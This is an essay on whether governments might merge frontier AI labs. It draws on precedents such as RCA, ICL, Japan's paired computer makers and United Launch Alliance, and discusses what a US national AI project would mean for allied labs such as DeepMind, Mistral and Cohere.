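The calculation also depends on training runs quadrupling in size every year, and Chinese labs have good reason to keep theirs from growing that fast. In January 2026 Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said that Chinese developers were turning to lighter models and more efficient designs, and that the returns from adding computing power were slowing. If runs only doubled in size each year, matching the growth in chip supply, eight labs could keep going indefinitely. A chip shortage also makes it more useful to have several labs looking for ways to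 use fewer chips.

Higher prices also help the labs survive. Companies that once sold access at a loss can now charge more, though Semafor's *China’s AI giants target enterprise profits* described Alibaba and DeepSeek as still fighting a price war in the summer of 2026.

The scarcity of chips is a more convincing argument for fewer labs than for mergers. A lab that runs out of chips can stop training frontier models and adapt DeepSeek's or Alibaba's open-weight models instead. That costs far less than a merger and requires no one's permission.

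## What happened when governments merged technology companies

No government is known to have merged two frontier AI labs, so the best evidence on how such a merger might turn out comes from older industries. Governments arranged or approved combinations of leading companies in American radio in 1919, British computers in 1968, Japanese computers in 1971 and American rockets in 2006. The British computer and American rocket combinations put rivals under one management, as a merger of AI labs would. The radio companies mainly pooled their patents, and the Japanese computer makers shared research while still competing.

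### The Radio Corporation of America

In 1919 the best machine for sending radio messages across the Atlantic was the Alexanderson alternator, built by General Electric (GE). The British company Marconi wanted to buy 24 of them for about $3 million, with exclusive rights to the technology. Its subsidiary had been the leading commercial radio operator in the United States before World War I. Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and American naval officers did not want it to dominate radio as well.

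The Navy had backed a bill to give the government a permanent monopoly over radio, but Congress would not pass it. In April 1919 two officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, asked GE to turn Marconi down and help set up an American radio company. They could not order GE to do this, but the government had taken over Marconi's American stations during the war and was reluctant to return them, which gave Marconi good reason to sell. That autumn GE formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) and put the stations and patents of Marconi's American subsidiary into it.

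The US government paid nothing and took no shares in RCA. The company's rules limited foreigners to a fifth of the stock, required directors to be American citizens, and let a government representative attend board meetings.

RCA's owners then used the company to end a patent dispute. Marconi's subsidiary had held the patent on an early vacuum tube, and the telephone company AT&T owned the patent on an improvement that made the tube far more useful. Neither could sell the improved tube without the other's permission. The Navy urged the companies to settle, and by 1921 GE, AT&T, Westinghouse and RCA had licensed roughly 2,000 patents to each other. They could now build better radios, though their laboratories stayed separate.

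RCA's founders had planned for a business in long-distance messages, but by 1922 Americans were buying radios to listen to broadcasts. GE made 60% of the sets that RCA sold and Westinghouse made 40%. RCA had to agree on designs with both, which made it slow to bring out new models. Hundreds of smaller companies entered the market, many ignoring RCA's patents. In 1924 RCA sold about $50 million of equipment, while Americans spent roughly $350 million on radios and parts. In 1927 RCA began licensing its patents to its main competitors in exchange for 7.5% of their sales.

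The Navy helped create RCA in 1919 because it wanted an American company strong enough to compete with Marconi, and it got one. In 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA and its owners for monopoly, and under a settlement in 1932, GE and Westinghouse gave up their shares. But RCA became most inventive after the settlement, when it had its own factories and research staff, and it went on to become a leader in television.

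### International Computers Limited

By the mid-1960s IBM sold most of the world's computers and had committed about $5 billion to one family of machines, the System/360. Britain's Labour government believed that no single British company could afford to compete with IBM. In 1967 a public body lent English Electric £15 million to buy Elliott Automation. In 1968 the technology minister, Tony Benn, arranged for English Electric's computer business to merge with its larger rival, International Computers and Tabulators (ICT). The new company, International Computers Limited (ICL), was the largest computer maker outside the United States.

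The British government spent £17 million on the merger that created ICL: £13.5 million in research grants and £3.5 million for 10.5% of the shares. That was less than 1% of what IBM had committed to the System/360. Ministers also told their departments to prefer ICL's larger computers, often without asking other companies to bid. This preference probably mattered more than the grants because it gave ICL a customer that IBM could not easily take.

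The merger left ICL with two product lines that could not run each other's programs. ICT's 1900 series handled data in 24-bit units, while English Electric's System 4 used 32-bit units and resembled IBM's machines. If ICL had dropped either line, that line's customers would have had to rewrite their software, and might have decided to rewrite it for an IBM machine. ICL therefore kept selling both and began work on a third design to replace them.

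ICL launched its new range, the 2900 series, in October 1974, more than six years after the merger. The government had lent it another £40 million to finish the range. Many customers then ran their old 1900 series programs on the new machines in a special mode, so they gained little from the new design at first.

ICL did well for several years. A public body raised the state's stake to about a quarter, and Margaret Thatcher's government sold that stake in 1979. Then a recession, a strong pound and IBM's price cuts nearly bankrupted the company. Although the government disliked rescuing companies, in 1981 it guaranteed £200 million of ICL's loans and insisted on new managers. They cut costs and began buying advanced chips from Fujitsu, a Japanese competitor. The workforce fell from 33,000 in 1980 to 20,000 in 1985. In 1990, 22 years after the merger that created Britain's national champion,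 Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL.

The merger that created ICL can't easily be called a failure, because ICT and English Electric might have collapsed sooner on their own. ICL kept computer design in Britain for two more decades. But the merger did not give it enough money to match IBM, and integrating the two product lines used up much of its research effort when delay would hurt it most.

### Japan's three pairs

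Japan had six large computer makers in 1971, all much smaller than IBM. IBM had just announced a new family of machines, and the United States was pressing Japan to open its market to imports. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted fewer and stronger companies, but they refused to merge. MITI offered them research money if they worked in pairs:

- Fujitsu and Hitachi, the strongest pair, would develop large computers that could run IBM's software.
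- NEC and Toshiba would build on designs they had licensed from American companies.
- Mitsubishi Electric and Oki would make smaller and more specialised machines.

From 1972 to 1976 the Japanese government gave the three pairs of companies about 57 billion yen, which was close to $200 million at the time and several times what Britain had spent on ICL. The companies had to match the public money with their own, and each kept its own factories, brand and sales staff.

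The partners cooperated less than MITI had hoped. Fujitsu and Hitachi agreed on a common standard and divided the computer sizes between them so that neither had to develop a full range. But each designed its own machines, and their salesmen competed for the same customers. The arrangement avoided some duplicated work without forcing the choice between two finished product lines that ICL's managers had faced.

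The new machines were already coming onto the market when Japan removed its import limits on computers in late 1975. Fujitsu overtook IBM's Japanese subsidiary in domestic sales in 1979. By then Toshiba had left the large-computer business and Oki had turned mainly to other equipment, so market pressure had brought about part of the consolidation that MITI had sought through mergers.

Government money was only one reason for this success. Japan had protected its computer makers from imports for years, a jointly owned leasing company helped customers pay for Japanese machines, and the state telephone company bought many of them. Fujitsu also learned from its investment in the American company founded by Gene Amdahl, who had helped design the System/360. Copying IBM also led to legal trouble. In 1982 American prosecutors charged employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi with trying to obtain IBM's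 secrets, and Fujitsu later had to pay IBM hundreds of millions of dollars over software.

Pairing companies worked when they were trying to catch up with a known design. By the 1990s, small, cheap computers were replacing the large machines MITI had helped them build, and American companies supplied the most important chips and software for the small ones.

### United Launch Alliance

Boeing and Lockheed Martin each developed a new rocket in the 1990s, expecting to launch many commercial satellites. The customers did not appear, so the Pentagon paid to keep both companies in business. In May 2005, Boeing and Lockheed Martin agreed to combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). Each contributed a business worth more than $530.7 million and no cash changed hands, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent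 Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006). The companies proposed the merger themselves, but it needed FTC approval, and the Pentagon's opinion mattered a great deal.

The FTC's staff opposed the merger. Moiseyev (2006), who led the review, warned the Pentagon that combining the only two suppliers would create "a durable monopoly", with higher prices and less innovation. The companies claimed that they could save about $150 million a year, a little over a quarter of the nearly $550 million a year that the government already planned to pay them for their fixed costs. Moiseyev doubted that a monopoly would pass on much of the saving.

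The Pentagon agreed with him about the money. In its letter to the FTC, the Department of Defense (2006) accepted that higher prices were likely and found the savings too small to justify the loss of competition. It still supported the merger because it expected more reliable rockets. Launch crews make fewer mistakes when they work often, and there were too few launches to keep two crews in practice. It also expected one company to solve problems faster. Boeing had recently replaced a faulty battery with Lockheed's, but the two companies had spent over two months arguing about the contract.

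The Pentagon did not accept this reasoning for every merger. In 2001 it had opposed General Dynamics' purchase of Newport News Shipbuilding because the deal would have left only one builder of nuclear ships, and it saw no comparable gain for national security. Three FTC commissioners later argued that security needs no separate test. Kovacic (2007), in *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, held that such reviews should look at price, quality and innovation, as in any other industry. By that standard, officials who wanted to merge two AI labs would have to show that the merged lab would build safer or better models, not just that AI matters to national defence.

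The FTC approved the merger in October 2006 by a 5–0 vote (FTC 2006). Its conditions addressed the monopoly's side effects, not the monopoly itself. ULA had to treat all satellite makers equally, keep competitors' secrets from its parents, Boeing and Lockheed, and accept a compliance officer chosen by the defense secretary. When either parent sold the government a satellite with its launch included, it had to consider other companies' rockets fairly. This condition was meant to protect new companies such as SpaceX, which had objected to the settlement in *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006). The FTC considered SpaceX's chances of entering the market uncertain.

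ULA moved most of its engineers to Denver and its manufacturing to Decatur, Alabama. It kept both rockets, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed's Atlas V, because national policy required a backup in case one failed. *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (Chaplain, 2014), Senate testimony from Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported that ULA had merged the two operations successfully and had an unequalled record of mission success. The Pentagon got the reliability it had asked for, though nobody can know how two separate companies would have done.

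It also got the higher costs. Chaplain reports that the launch programme concentrated on success and paid little attention to cost until 2010, when officials realised that spending was growing unsustainably. From 2011 to 2014 the Air Force's budget for about six launches a year rose by 60%, according to *Senate Hearing 113-762*. The programme's cost report for March 2012 showed that costs had grown past the legal limit at which the Pentagon must notify Congress, according to a later Department of Defense report. SpaceNews reported that the GAO eventually put the increase in cost per launch over two decades at 222%.

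The merger does not explain all of that increase. The two decades include years before the 2006 merger, and the government had to cover almost all the fixed costs because there were few commercial customers. The Pentagon also bought rockets one at a time, which is expensive. But the Pentagon had no second supplier to compare prices with, and for years it did not collect figures on what ULA paid for engines and parts. Once officials had those figures, they negotiated a better price for 35 rocket cores in 2013.

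### How SpaceX got in

In May 2015, the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 to launch military satellites, almost nine years after the FTC had approved ULA. SpaceX had survived until then largely because NASA, a different part of the government, paid it to develop a cargo ship and fly supplies to the International Space Station. SpaceX had also sued the Air Force in 2014 over its large order from ULA.

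In April 2016 SpaceX won a contract to launch a GPS satellite for $82.7 million, in the first such competition for more than ten years, according to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Air Force Awards GPS III Launch Services Contract* (2016). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Saving Money in Space* reported that the price was about 40% below the government's estimate for earlier missions. ULA did not bid, citing accounting problems and limits on its Russian engines, and a former executive also mentioned SpaceX's low prices, according to Fortune's *SpaceX breaks Boeing Lockheed monopoly on military space launches* (2016).

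Later contracts show a similar gap. The 2018 prices below are from the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Air Force Awards Launch Services Contracts to SpaceX and ULA*, and the 2026 price is from Defense Daily's *$1.6 Billion In NSSL Phase 3, Lane 1 Task Orders Awarded*.

| Contract | Company | Launches | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS satellite, 2016 | SpaceX | 1 | $82.7 million |
| GPS satellites, 2018 | SpaceX | 3 | $96.9 million |
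| AFSPC-8 and AFSPC-12, 2018 | ULA | 2 | $175.9 million |
| Falcon 9 launches from California, 2026 | SpaceX | 18 | About $89 million |

ULA's two missions were harder because they had to reach a higher orbit, which explains part of the difference. ULA's response to its new rival is better evidence that competition mattered. It cut the price of an Atlas V launch to less than $100 million, decided to drop the costly Delta IV and planned to shed 875 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce, according to Fortune (2016). It could presumably have made some of these savings before the rival appeared.

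The Space Force now tries to keep several suppliers. In April 2025 it divided $13.5 billion of contracts among SpaceX, ULA and Blue Origin (Albon 2025, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). In July 2026 it allowed two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity, to compete as well (Novelly 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*).

Having more approved companies has not given the Pentagon many usable rockets. ULA's future depends on one new rocket, Vulcan, and the company flew only five times in 2024 and six in 2025, according to Spaceflight Now's *ULA sets sights on ramping up launch cadence in 2026* (2026). After a booster problem grounded Vulcan in February 2026, the Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). ULA received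 later missions in exchange, so it did not lose the contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026). Vulcan returned to flight on November 15 and failed to reach orbit. It was the first mission ULA had lost, according to Aviation Week's *ULA’s Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time* (2026).

Only ULA and SpaceX had rockets certified for the most sensitive military missions that autumn, so the Pentagon depended on SpaceX while Vulcan was grounded. The Pentagon had supported the ULA merger in 2006 partly to keep two working rockets, but twenty years later its only backup for ULA comes from SpaceX, which was not part of the merger.

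### Integration and new competitors

Merging the companies' products was harder than merging their management. ICL took six years to replace its two computer families, and ULA kept two separate rockets for more than a decade before replacing them with Vulcan. A merged AI lab might move faster, because its customers use a model over the internet and can often switch with a few changes to their software. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged, their customers would still have to test the new model on their own work, and some might go to a foreign or open-weight model instead. Like ICL, the researchers would have to choose whether to keep training both Claude and GPT and save little, or stop one and lose what its team knew best.

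Pooling seems to have worked best where it solved a narrow problem. The radio companies could not legally build the tube they needed until they shared their patents, and Fujitsu and Hitachi wanted to avoid developing the same machines twice. AI labs could get similar benefits without merging, by sharing safety research or taking turns with scarce chips. But if the next model needs more chips than any lab has, for too long to let labs take turns, the rocket merger that created ULA is the closer comparison. The Pentagon supported it because there was too little work to keep two launch crews in practice. A government might merge two AI labs for a similar reason, if there were too few chips to keep both at the frontier.

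New competitors limited the harm in radio and rockets, but they depended on conditions that a government could remove. Small radio makers could buy parts cheaply and ignore RCA's patents for a few years. SpaceX had a wealthy founder and a second government customer. A new AI lab would need tens of thousands of advanced chips and could not start if officials had reserved those chips for a merged project. If a government banned frontier training outside the project to stop rivals from racing, it would also keep out any new competitor that could limit the harm as SpaceX did.

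The hardest trade-off in applying these cases to AI is between the benefits of competition and the risk of disaster. In the rocket industry, a new competitor brought lower prices and a backup launcher. People who want to merge AI labs for safety see a new competitor as another lab that could cause a disaster. They could accept high costs like those of United Launch Alliance (ULA) in exchange for caution, much as the Pentagon accepted ULA's costs in exchange for reliability.

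### The limits of four cases

Four cases are too few to show how often such mergers succeed, especially since they were chosen for being well known, and other cases would give a different impression. France created a computer champion, CII, in 1966 and gave up on it ten years later, merging it into a partly American-owned company. European governments did far better with Airbus, a partnership of aircraft makers that began in 1970 and grew into Boeing's equal. China's merger of its two train makers into CRRC could also be included, though one state body already controlled both.

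The effects of merging in these cases also cannot be separated from the effects of the government support that came with it. ICL got preferential government orders, Japan's computer makers got protection from imports, and ULA had a contract that covered its fixed costs. A merged AI lab would probably get some mix of these, and its results would be just as hard to explain.

ICL and the Japanese companies were trying to catch up with a foreign company whose products they could study. China's labs are in a similar position, so the Japanese example may be more useful to Beijing than to Washington. The leading American labs have nobody ahead of them to copy, and it is harder for one organisation to choose the right approach when no one has shown what works.

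AI also changes faster than any of these industries did. If merging two labs took as long as ICL took to release its new range, the merged lab would miss several generations of models. A government would also have far more to lose if the merger went badly, because OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth about $2.5 trillion, whereas Britain created ICL with £17 million.

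## What a US national project would mean for labs in allied countries

If the US merged its AI labs, the US government could absorb a lab from an allied country such as Britain, France, Canada, Japan or South Korea into the project, admit it as a partner, or cut it off from American chips and models. The allies could also build their own alternative. Britain went through versions of all four with the atomic bomb between 1943 and 1958.

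### The allied labs in late 2026

| Lab | Headquarters | Owners | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | London | Alphabet | Google's own chips and data centres |
| Mistral | Paris | Founders and investors, including the Dutch company ASML, Nvidia and France's public investment bank | Nvidia chips, some in its own data centre near Paris |
| Cohere | Toronto | Investors, including Nvidia; Canada is buying a stake | Mostly rented Nvidia chips |
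| Aleph Alpha | Heidelberg | Schwarz Group, a German retailer, is a major shareholder | Schwarz Group's cloud |
| SB Intuitions | Tokyo | SoftBank | SoftBank's Nvidia chips |
| Preferred Networks | Tokyo | Unlisted; investors include Toyota | Nvidia chips and some of its own design |
| LG AI Research | Seoul | LG | Nvidia chips |
| SK Telecom | Seoul | Listed; part of the SK group | Nvidia chips |

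Google DeepMind is the only one of these labs that clearly trains at the frontier, and it is only partly British. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for £400 million. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an American lab.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they would merge, promising a "globally competitive AI champion", according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), and signed the agreement in September. The company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). The Canadian and German governments supported the merger, but Aleph Alpha had already given up building large language models, according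 to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Aleph Alpha had less than €1 million of revenue in 2023, while Cohere had $240 million of recurring revenue in 2025, according to *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* (Marchandon). Cohere gains a research office, German government customers and computing power from Schwarz Group, but not a second frontier lab.

On October 29 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced that the federal government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. A state-owned corporation will invest the money in stages as Cohere meets its milestones, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. Cohere (2026) puts the company's value in this funding round at C$35.7 billion, so the full investment would buy about 4.5% of it. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* quotes Canada's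 AI minister, Evan Solomon, as saying the stake gave Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". A 4.5% stake alone would not give Canada control, though Cohere has agreed to keep its headquarters there.

Japan may be closer to a state-directed merger. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to give about 1 trillion yen over five years to a new company in which SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others would develop a large model together. If these companies stopped training their own frontier models, they would effectively have merged their labs.

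South Korea has run a contest between its labs instead of merging them. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to receive chips, data and money, and planned to drop the weakest in stages until two remained. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and Naver, whose model had reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. The losing teams can keep training models with their own money, so the contest reduces the number of labs the state supports but not necessarily the total number.

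### The limits on foreign users in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

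The order relied on export controls. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. With such checks, a lab could cut off foreigners and keep its American customers, so another order of this kind would have fewer drawbacks for Washington.

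Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. A White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them and had used export controls as a last resort, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

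That weekend, Carney said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, The Decoder reported. Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been testing the model. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected his and other European reactions. Most came from opposition politicians and former ministers, several of them competing for the French presidency, but Benjamin Haddad, the serving French minister for Europe, also wanted Europe to invest more in its own technology.

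G7 leaders met in France a few days later and discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted access for Europe and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive. The leaders promised closer coordination, according to Euronext, but did not guarantee access.

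Washington withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. In the letter lifting them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again (Ya Libnan, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026, reprinted from Axios). Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026).

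Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release, under voluntary arrangements with the labs. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. Citing British press reports, Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had reversed its decision by October 11.

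The US government did all this while the labs were still private companies. Anthropic campaigned to get its foreign customers back. The head of a merged project working mainly for the US government would have less reason to campaign for foreign customers.

### Who could absorb DeepMind or Mistral

| Lever | DeepMind | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Alphabet, which Washington can pressure directly | Founders and investors, mostly outside Washington's reach |
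| Chips and cloud | Google | Nvidia for chips; its own data centre and cloud companies |
| Export licences | The US for models held there; Britain for know-how leaving Britain | The US for American chips; France for know-how leaving France |
| Visas | The US decides which staff can move there | The US decides which staff can move there |
| Power to block a sale | Britain | France |

If the United States merged its labs, it would probably get DeepMind's models along with the rest of Google's. Google could copy Gemini's weights to the project's data centres without moving anyone from London. DeepMind's researchers would be harder to bring in, since those who moved would need American visas and perhaps security clearances. If officials put the project's models under an order like the one in June, DeepMind's non-American staff could lose access to models they had helped to build.

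The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers block or undo the purchase of a company or its assets, including intellectual property, if the purchase threatens national security. They might use the Act if Alphabet moved DeepMind into a new company. But if the US government only gave Alphabet contracts and orders, there would be no purchase and the Act might not apply. Ministers could also require export licences for research leaving Britain. That would slow DeepMind, the country's most successful lab, and Google might respond by hiring elsewhere.

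Mistral would be harder to absorb. An investor from outside Europe needs the French government's approval to take more than a quarter of the votes in a company working on sensitive technologies such as AI. France has refused American buyers before. In 2020 it stopped Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes parts for military night-vision equipment.

An American company could still hire Mistral's researchers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. British competition officials classed the deal as a merger but allowed it. French officials could examine a similar deal for Mistral, but they could not stop individual researchers from resigning and moving to California. American visa rules would limit those moves more than French law would.

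### Britain and the bomb, 1941–1958

In July 1941 a British government committee known as MAUD concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and officials sent its findings to Washington. That October President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort to Winston Churchill, but the British thought they were ahead and were slow to respond. By the following summer the Americans had overtaken them. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to offer in a "merger".

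In January 1943 the Americans stopped sharing most of their work, arguing that Britain could not use it during the war. British officials studied building the plants themselves and found that these would take too many workers and materials. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, and the two signed the Quebec Agreement on August 19, 1943. Its main terms were:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.
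- Neither would give information about it to others without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.
- A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the joint work.

The British physicist James Chadwick took dozens of scientists to America. About two dozen worked at Los Alamos, and a larger group worked on uranium enrichment at Berkeley. General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, kept the British scientists away from the plutonium plants at Hanford. Other British scientists joined Canadian and French colleagues at a laboratory in Montreal. In July 1945, Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

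In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. But Roosevelt died the following April, and his officials could not find the American copy of the agreement. Most of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress banned sharing information about the bomb with any other country, including Britain.

British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. The next year Britain gave up its right to consent to American use of the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information that disappointed the British. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952, and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 made Americans more willing to work with allies. In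 1958 Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified, and that July the two countries signed an agreement that is still in force.

Allies considering an American AI project could learn from Britain's part in the American atomic bomb project that a president's promise may not survive a change of president, and that Congress can override it without knowing it exists. A treaty or a law would be safer. Britain also got better terms in 1958, when it had its own bomb, than in 1946, when it had only a share in America's. That is a reason to keep an independent lab even while joining a shared project.

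The comparison with AI has limits. The bomb scientists worked for the British government, which could offer their help and bring them home, whereas DeepMind's researchers work for Alphabet. Britain could also build its own reactors using what its scientists had learned, but a frontier lab needs a steady supply of new chips. Britain took almost six years from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, and an AI lab that fell six years behind would be badly out of date.

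### A partnership between Washington and its allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would include allies from the start. Members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries, along with companies such as Nvidia, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The governments and companies would share the cost of huge computing clusters and train frontier models on them.

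The partnership would begin with a pilot in which members order the next generation of AI chips in advance and use them to train one frontier model that all of them could use. If the pilot went well, they would build larger clusters. Later the partnership would take in the remaining private and national projects, and chip companies might sell their best chips only to it for a time. At that point the partnership would amount to a merger across several countries. DeepMind would join as part of Alphabet, while Mistral would have to join or try to keep up using older chips.

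Belfield compares private labs, an American national project and an allied project on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project best on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks it second to the national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he says the field has no consensus on them.

He gives the United States three main reasons to include its allies. They could share the cost, which might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They could also supply things America needs, such as Taiwanese chips, Canadian and British researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Finally, a joint project would frighten China less, because a president would find it hard to hide plans to use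 it in a surprise attack from so many partners.

Fear of a surprise attack matters only if the partners would know about one. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions, because it would not accept being outvoted. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by Americans. Partners would hear about decisions and might be able to comment on them, but their main power would be to leave. I think that power is weaker than it sounds, because a partner that left could stop future payments and perhaps withhold chips or researchers, but would leave behind the clusters it had helped pay for.

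Belfield takes the F-35 fighter jet programme as a model, in which allies paid part of the cost and got different levels of access. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Partners in such a programme may also have little control. In 2006 Britain, the largest foreign contributor, threatened not to buy the jets unless it could operate and upgrade them independently. Washington gave assurances but kept the source code. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air defences, and Turkey has not received the jets it had already paid for.

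The United States also has reason to object, since more partners mean more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, had come to Los Alamos with the British team. Belfield proposes strict vetting and American control of the sites to address this. But many secure government sites exclude foreigners, or people with close relatives in hostile countries, and similar rules could keep out some of the researchers the partnership was meant to attract.

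Belfield also cites the Manhattan Project as a warning, saying that Britain and Canada handed research and scientists to an American project that excluded them from decisions. This is a little too harsh about the war years, when Britain had seats on the committee and a right of consent, but it fairly describes what followed.

Washington currently offers allied labs only a role in its AI export programme. Under the programme's "national champions" part, which the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes, Mistral could supply the model in a package that ran on American chips. It would gain customers but take no part in American training runs. How an American project might bring in foreign projects still needs research, according to Barnett and Scher.

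### Cut off from chips and models

Washington could not easily deny chips to DeepMind without denying them to Google, but it could cut off the London office by forbidding Google to give foreigners access to its best models. That office might then be left with work on older models or on science, while the main Gemini team moved to California.

The French lab Mistral is more exposed. The Biden administration planned a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that exempted 18 close allies, including France but not Poland or Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025, before it took effect. A later president could introduce a similar system that exempts fewer countries.

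Under an export ban, Mistral could still use the chips it already has to serve customers and train smaller models, but it would fall behind quickly if frontier training runs kept growing. Suppose a frontier run takes three months on all of Mistral's chips today. If runs quadruple in size each year, one would take a year on the same chips next year and four years the year after. Mistral could rent foreign data centres, but many of the largest belong to American companies, which would have to obey the same ban.

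The Netherlands could retaliate by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines from factories that supply the American project. But those machines contain American parts, so Washington could hurt ASML in return. Allies also rely on the United States for security. Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would risk losing American protection against China, or that Britain or France could replace that protection.

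### An alternative without the United States

The allies could pool their own resources instead. Carney has called for Canada, Britain and European countries to join Japan and South Korea in sharing computing power, according to The Edge Singapore. The EU started a "tech sovereignty" programme early in June 2026, and the Cohere merger was older still. The US order to Anthropic later that month increased support for these efforts.

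European investments in AI are small by American standards. Belfield mentions reports from 2024 that the European Commission might spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. Spread over seven years, that would be about $16.5 billion a year, around a sixth of the yearly investment committed to Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI and its partners. In 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Schwarz Group is spending €11 billion to €13 billion on a German site of similar size, and Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, according to Marchandon.

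A joint effort would still buy American chips for at least several years. Nvidia owns shares in Mistral and Cohere, so it has a commercial interest in supplying them, but it would need permission if the US government imposed licences. The countries would have to agree on where to build, which lab to put in charge and who could use the models first. France would probably want Mistral to lead, while Canada now owns part of a competitor. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments were joining American efforts where they could and planning to "build around what we can't", Ya Libnan reported.

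Britain would have trouble bringing DeepMind into such an alliance. Parliament could nationalise the British company and compensate Alphabet, but the government would not get Google's chips or its American researchers, and the US government would surely object. Individual researchers could leave more easily, as Arthur Mensch did in 2023 when he left DeepMind's Paris office and founded Mistral with two former Meta researchers.

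## How likely a merger is

Allied labs would face those choices only if the US government merged American labs. The cases described so far give some idea of when governments direct mergers.

| Case | Trigger | Instrument | Who kept control | Rivals combined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA, 1919 | Marconi's bid for American radio technology | Naval persuasion | GE and its partners | Patents pooled, laboratories separate |
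| Manhattan Project, 1942 | War | Army contracts | The army | University teams only |
| ICL, 1968 | IBM's lead | Grants, shares, government orders | The company's managers | Yes |
| Japan's pairs, 1971 | IBM's lead | Research grants | Each company | No |
| Conrail, 1976 | Bankrupt railways | Act of Congress | A new company with federal money | Yes |
| ULA, 2006 | Too few launches | Merger approval | Boeing and Lockheed Martin | Yes |
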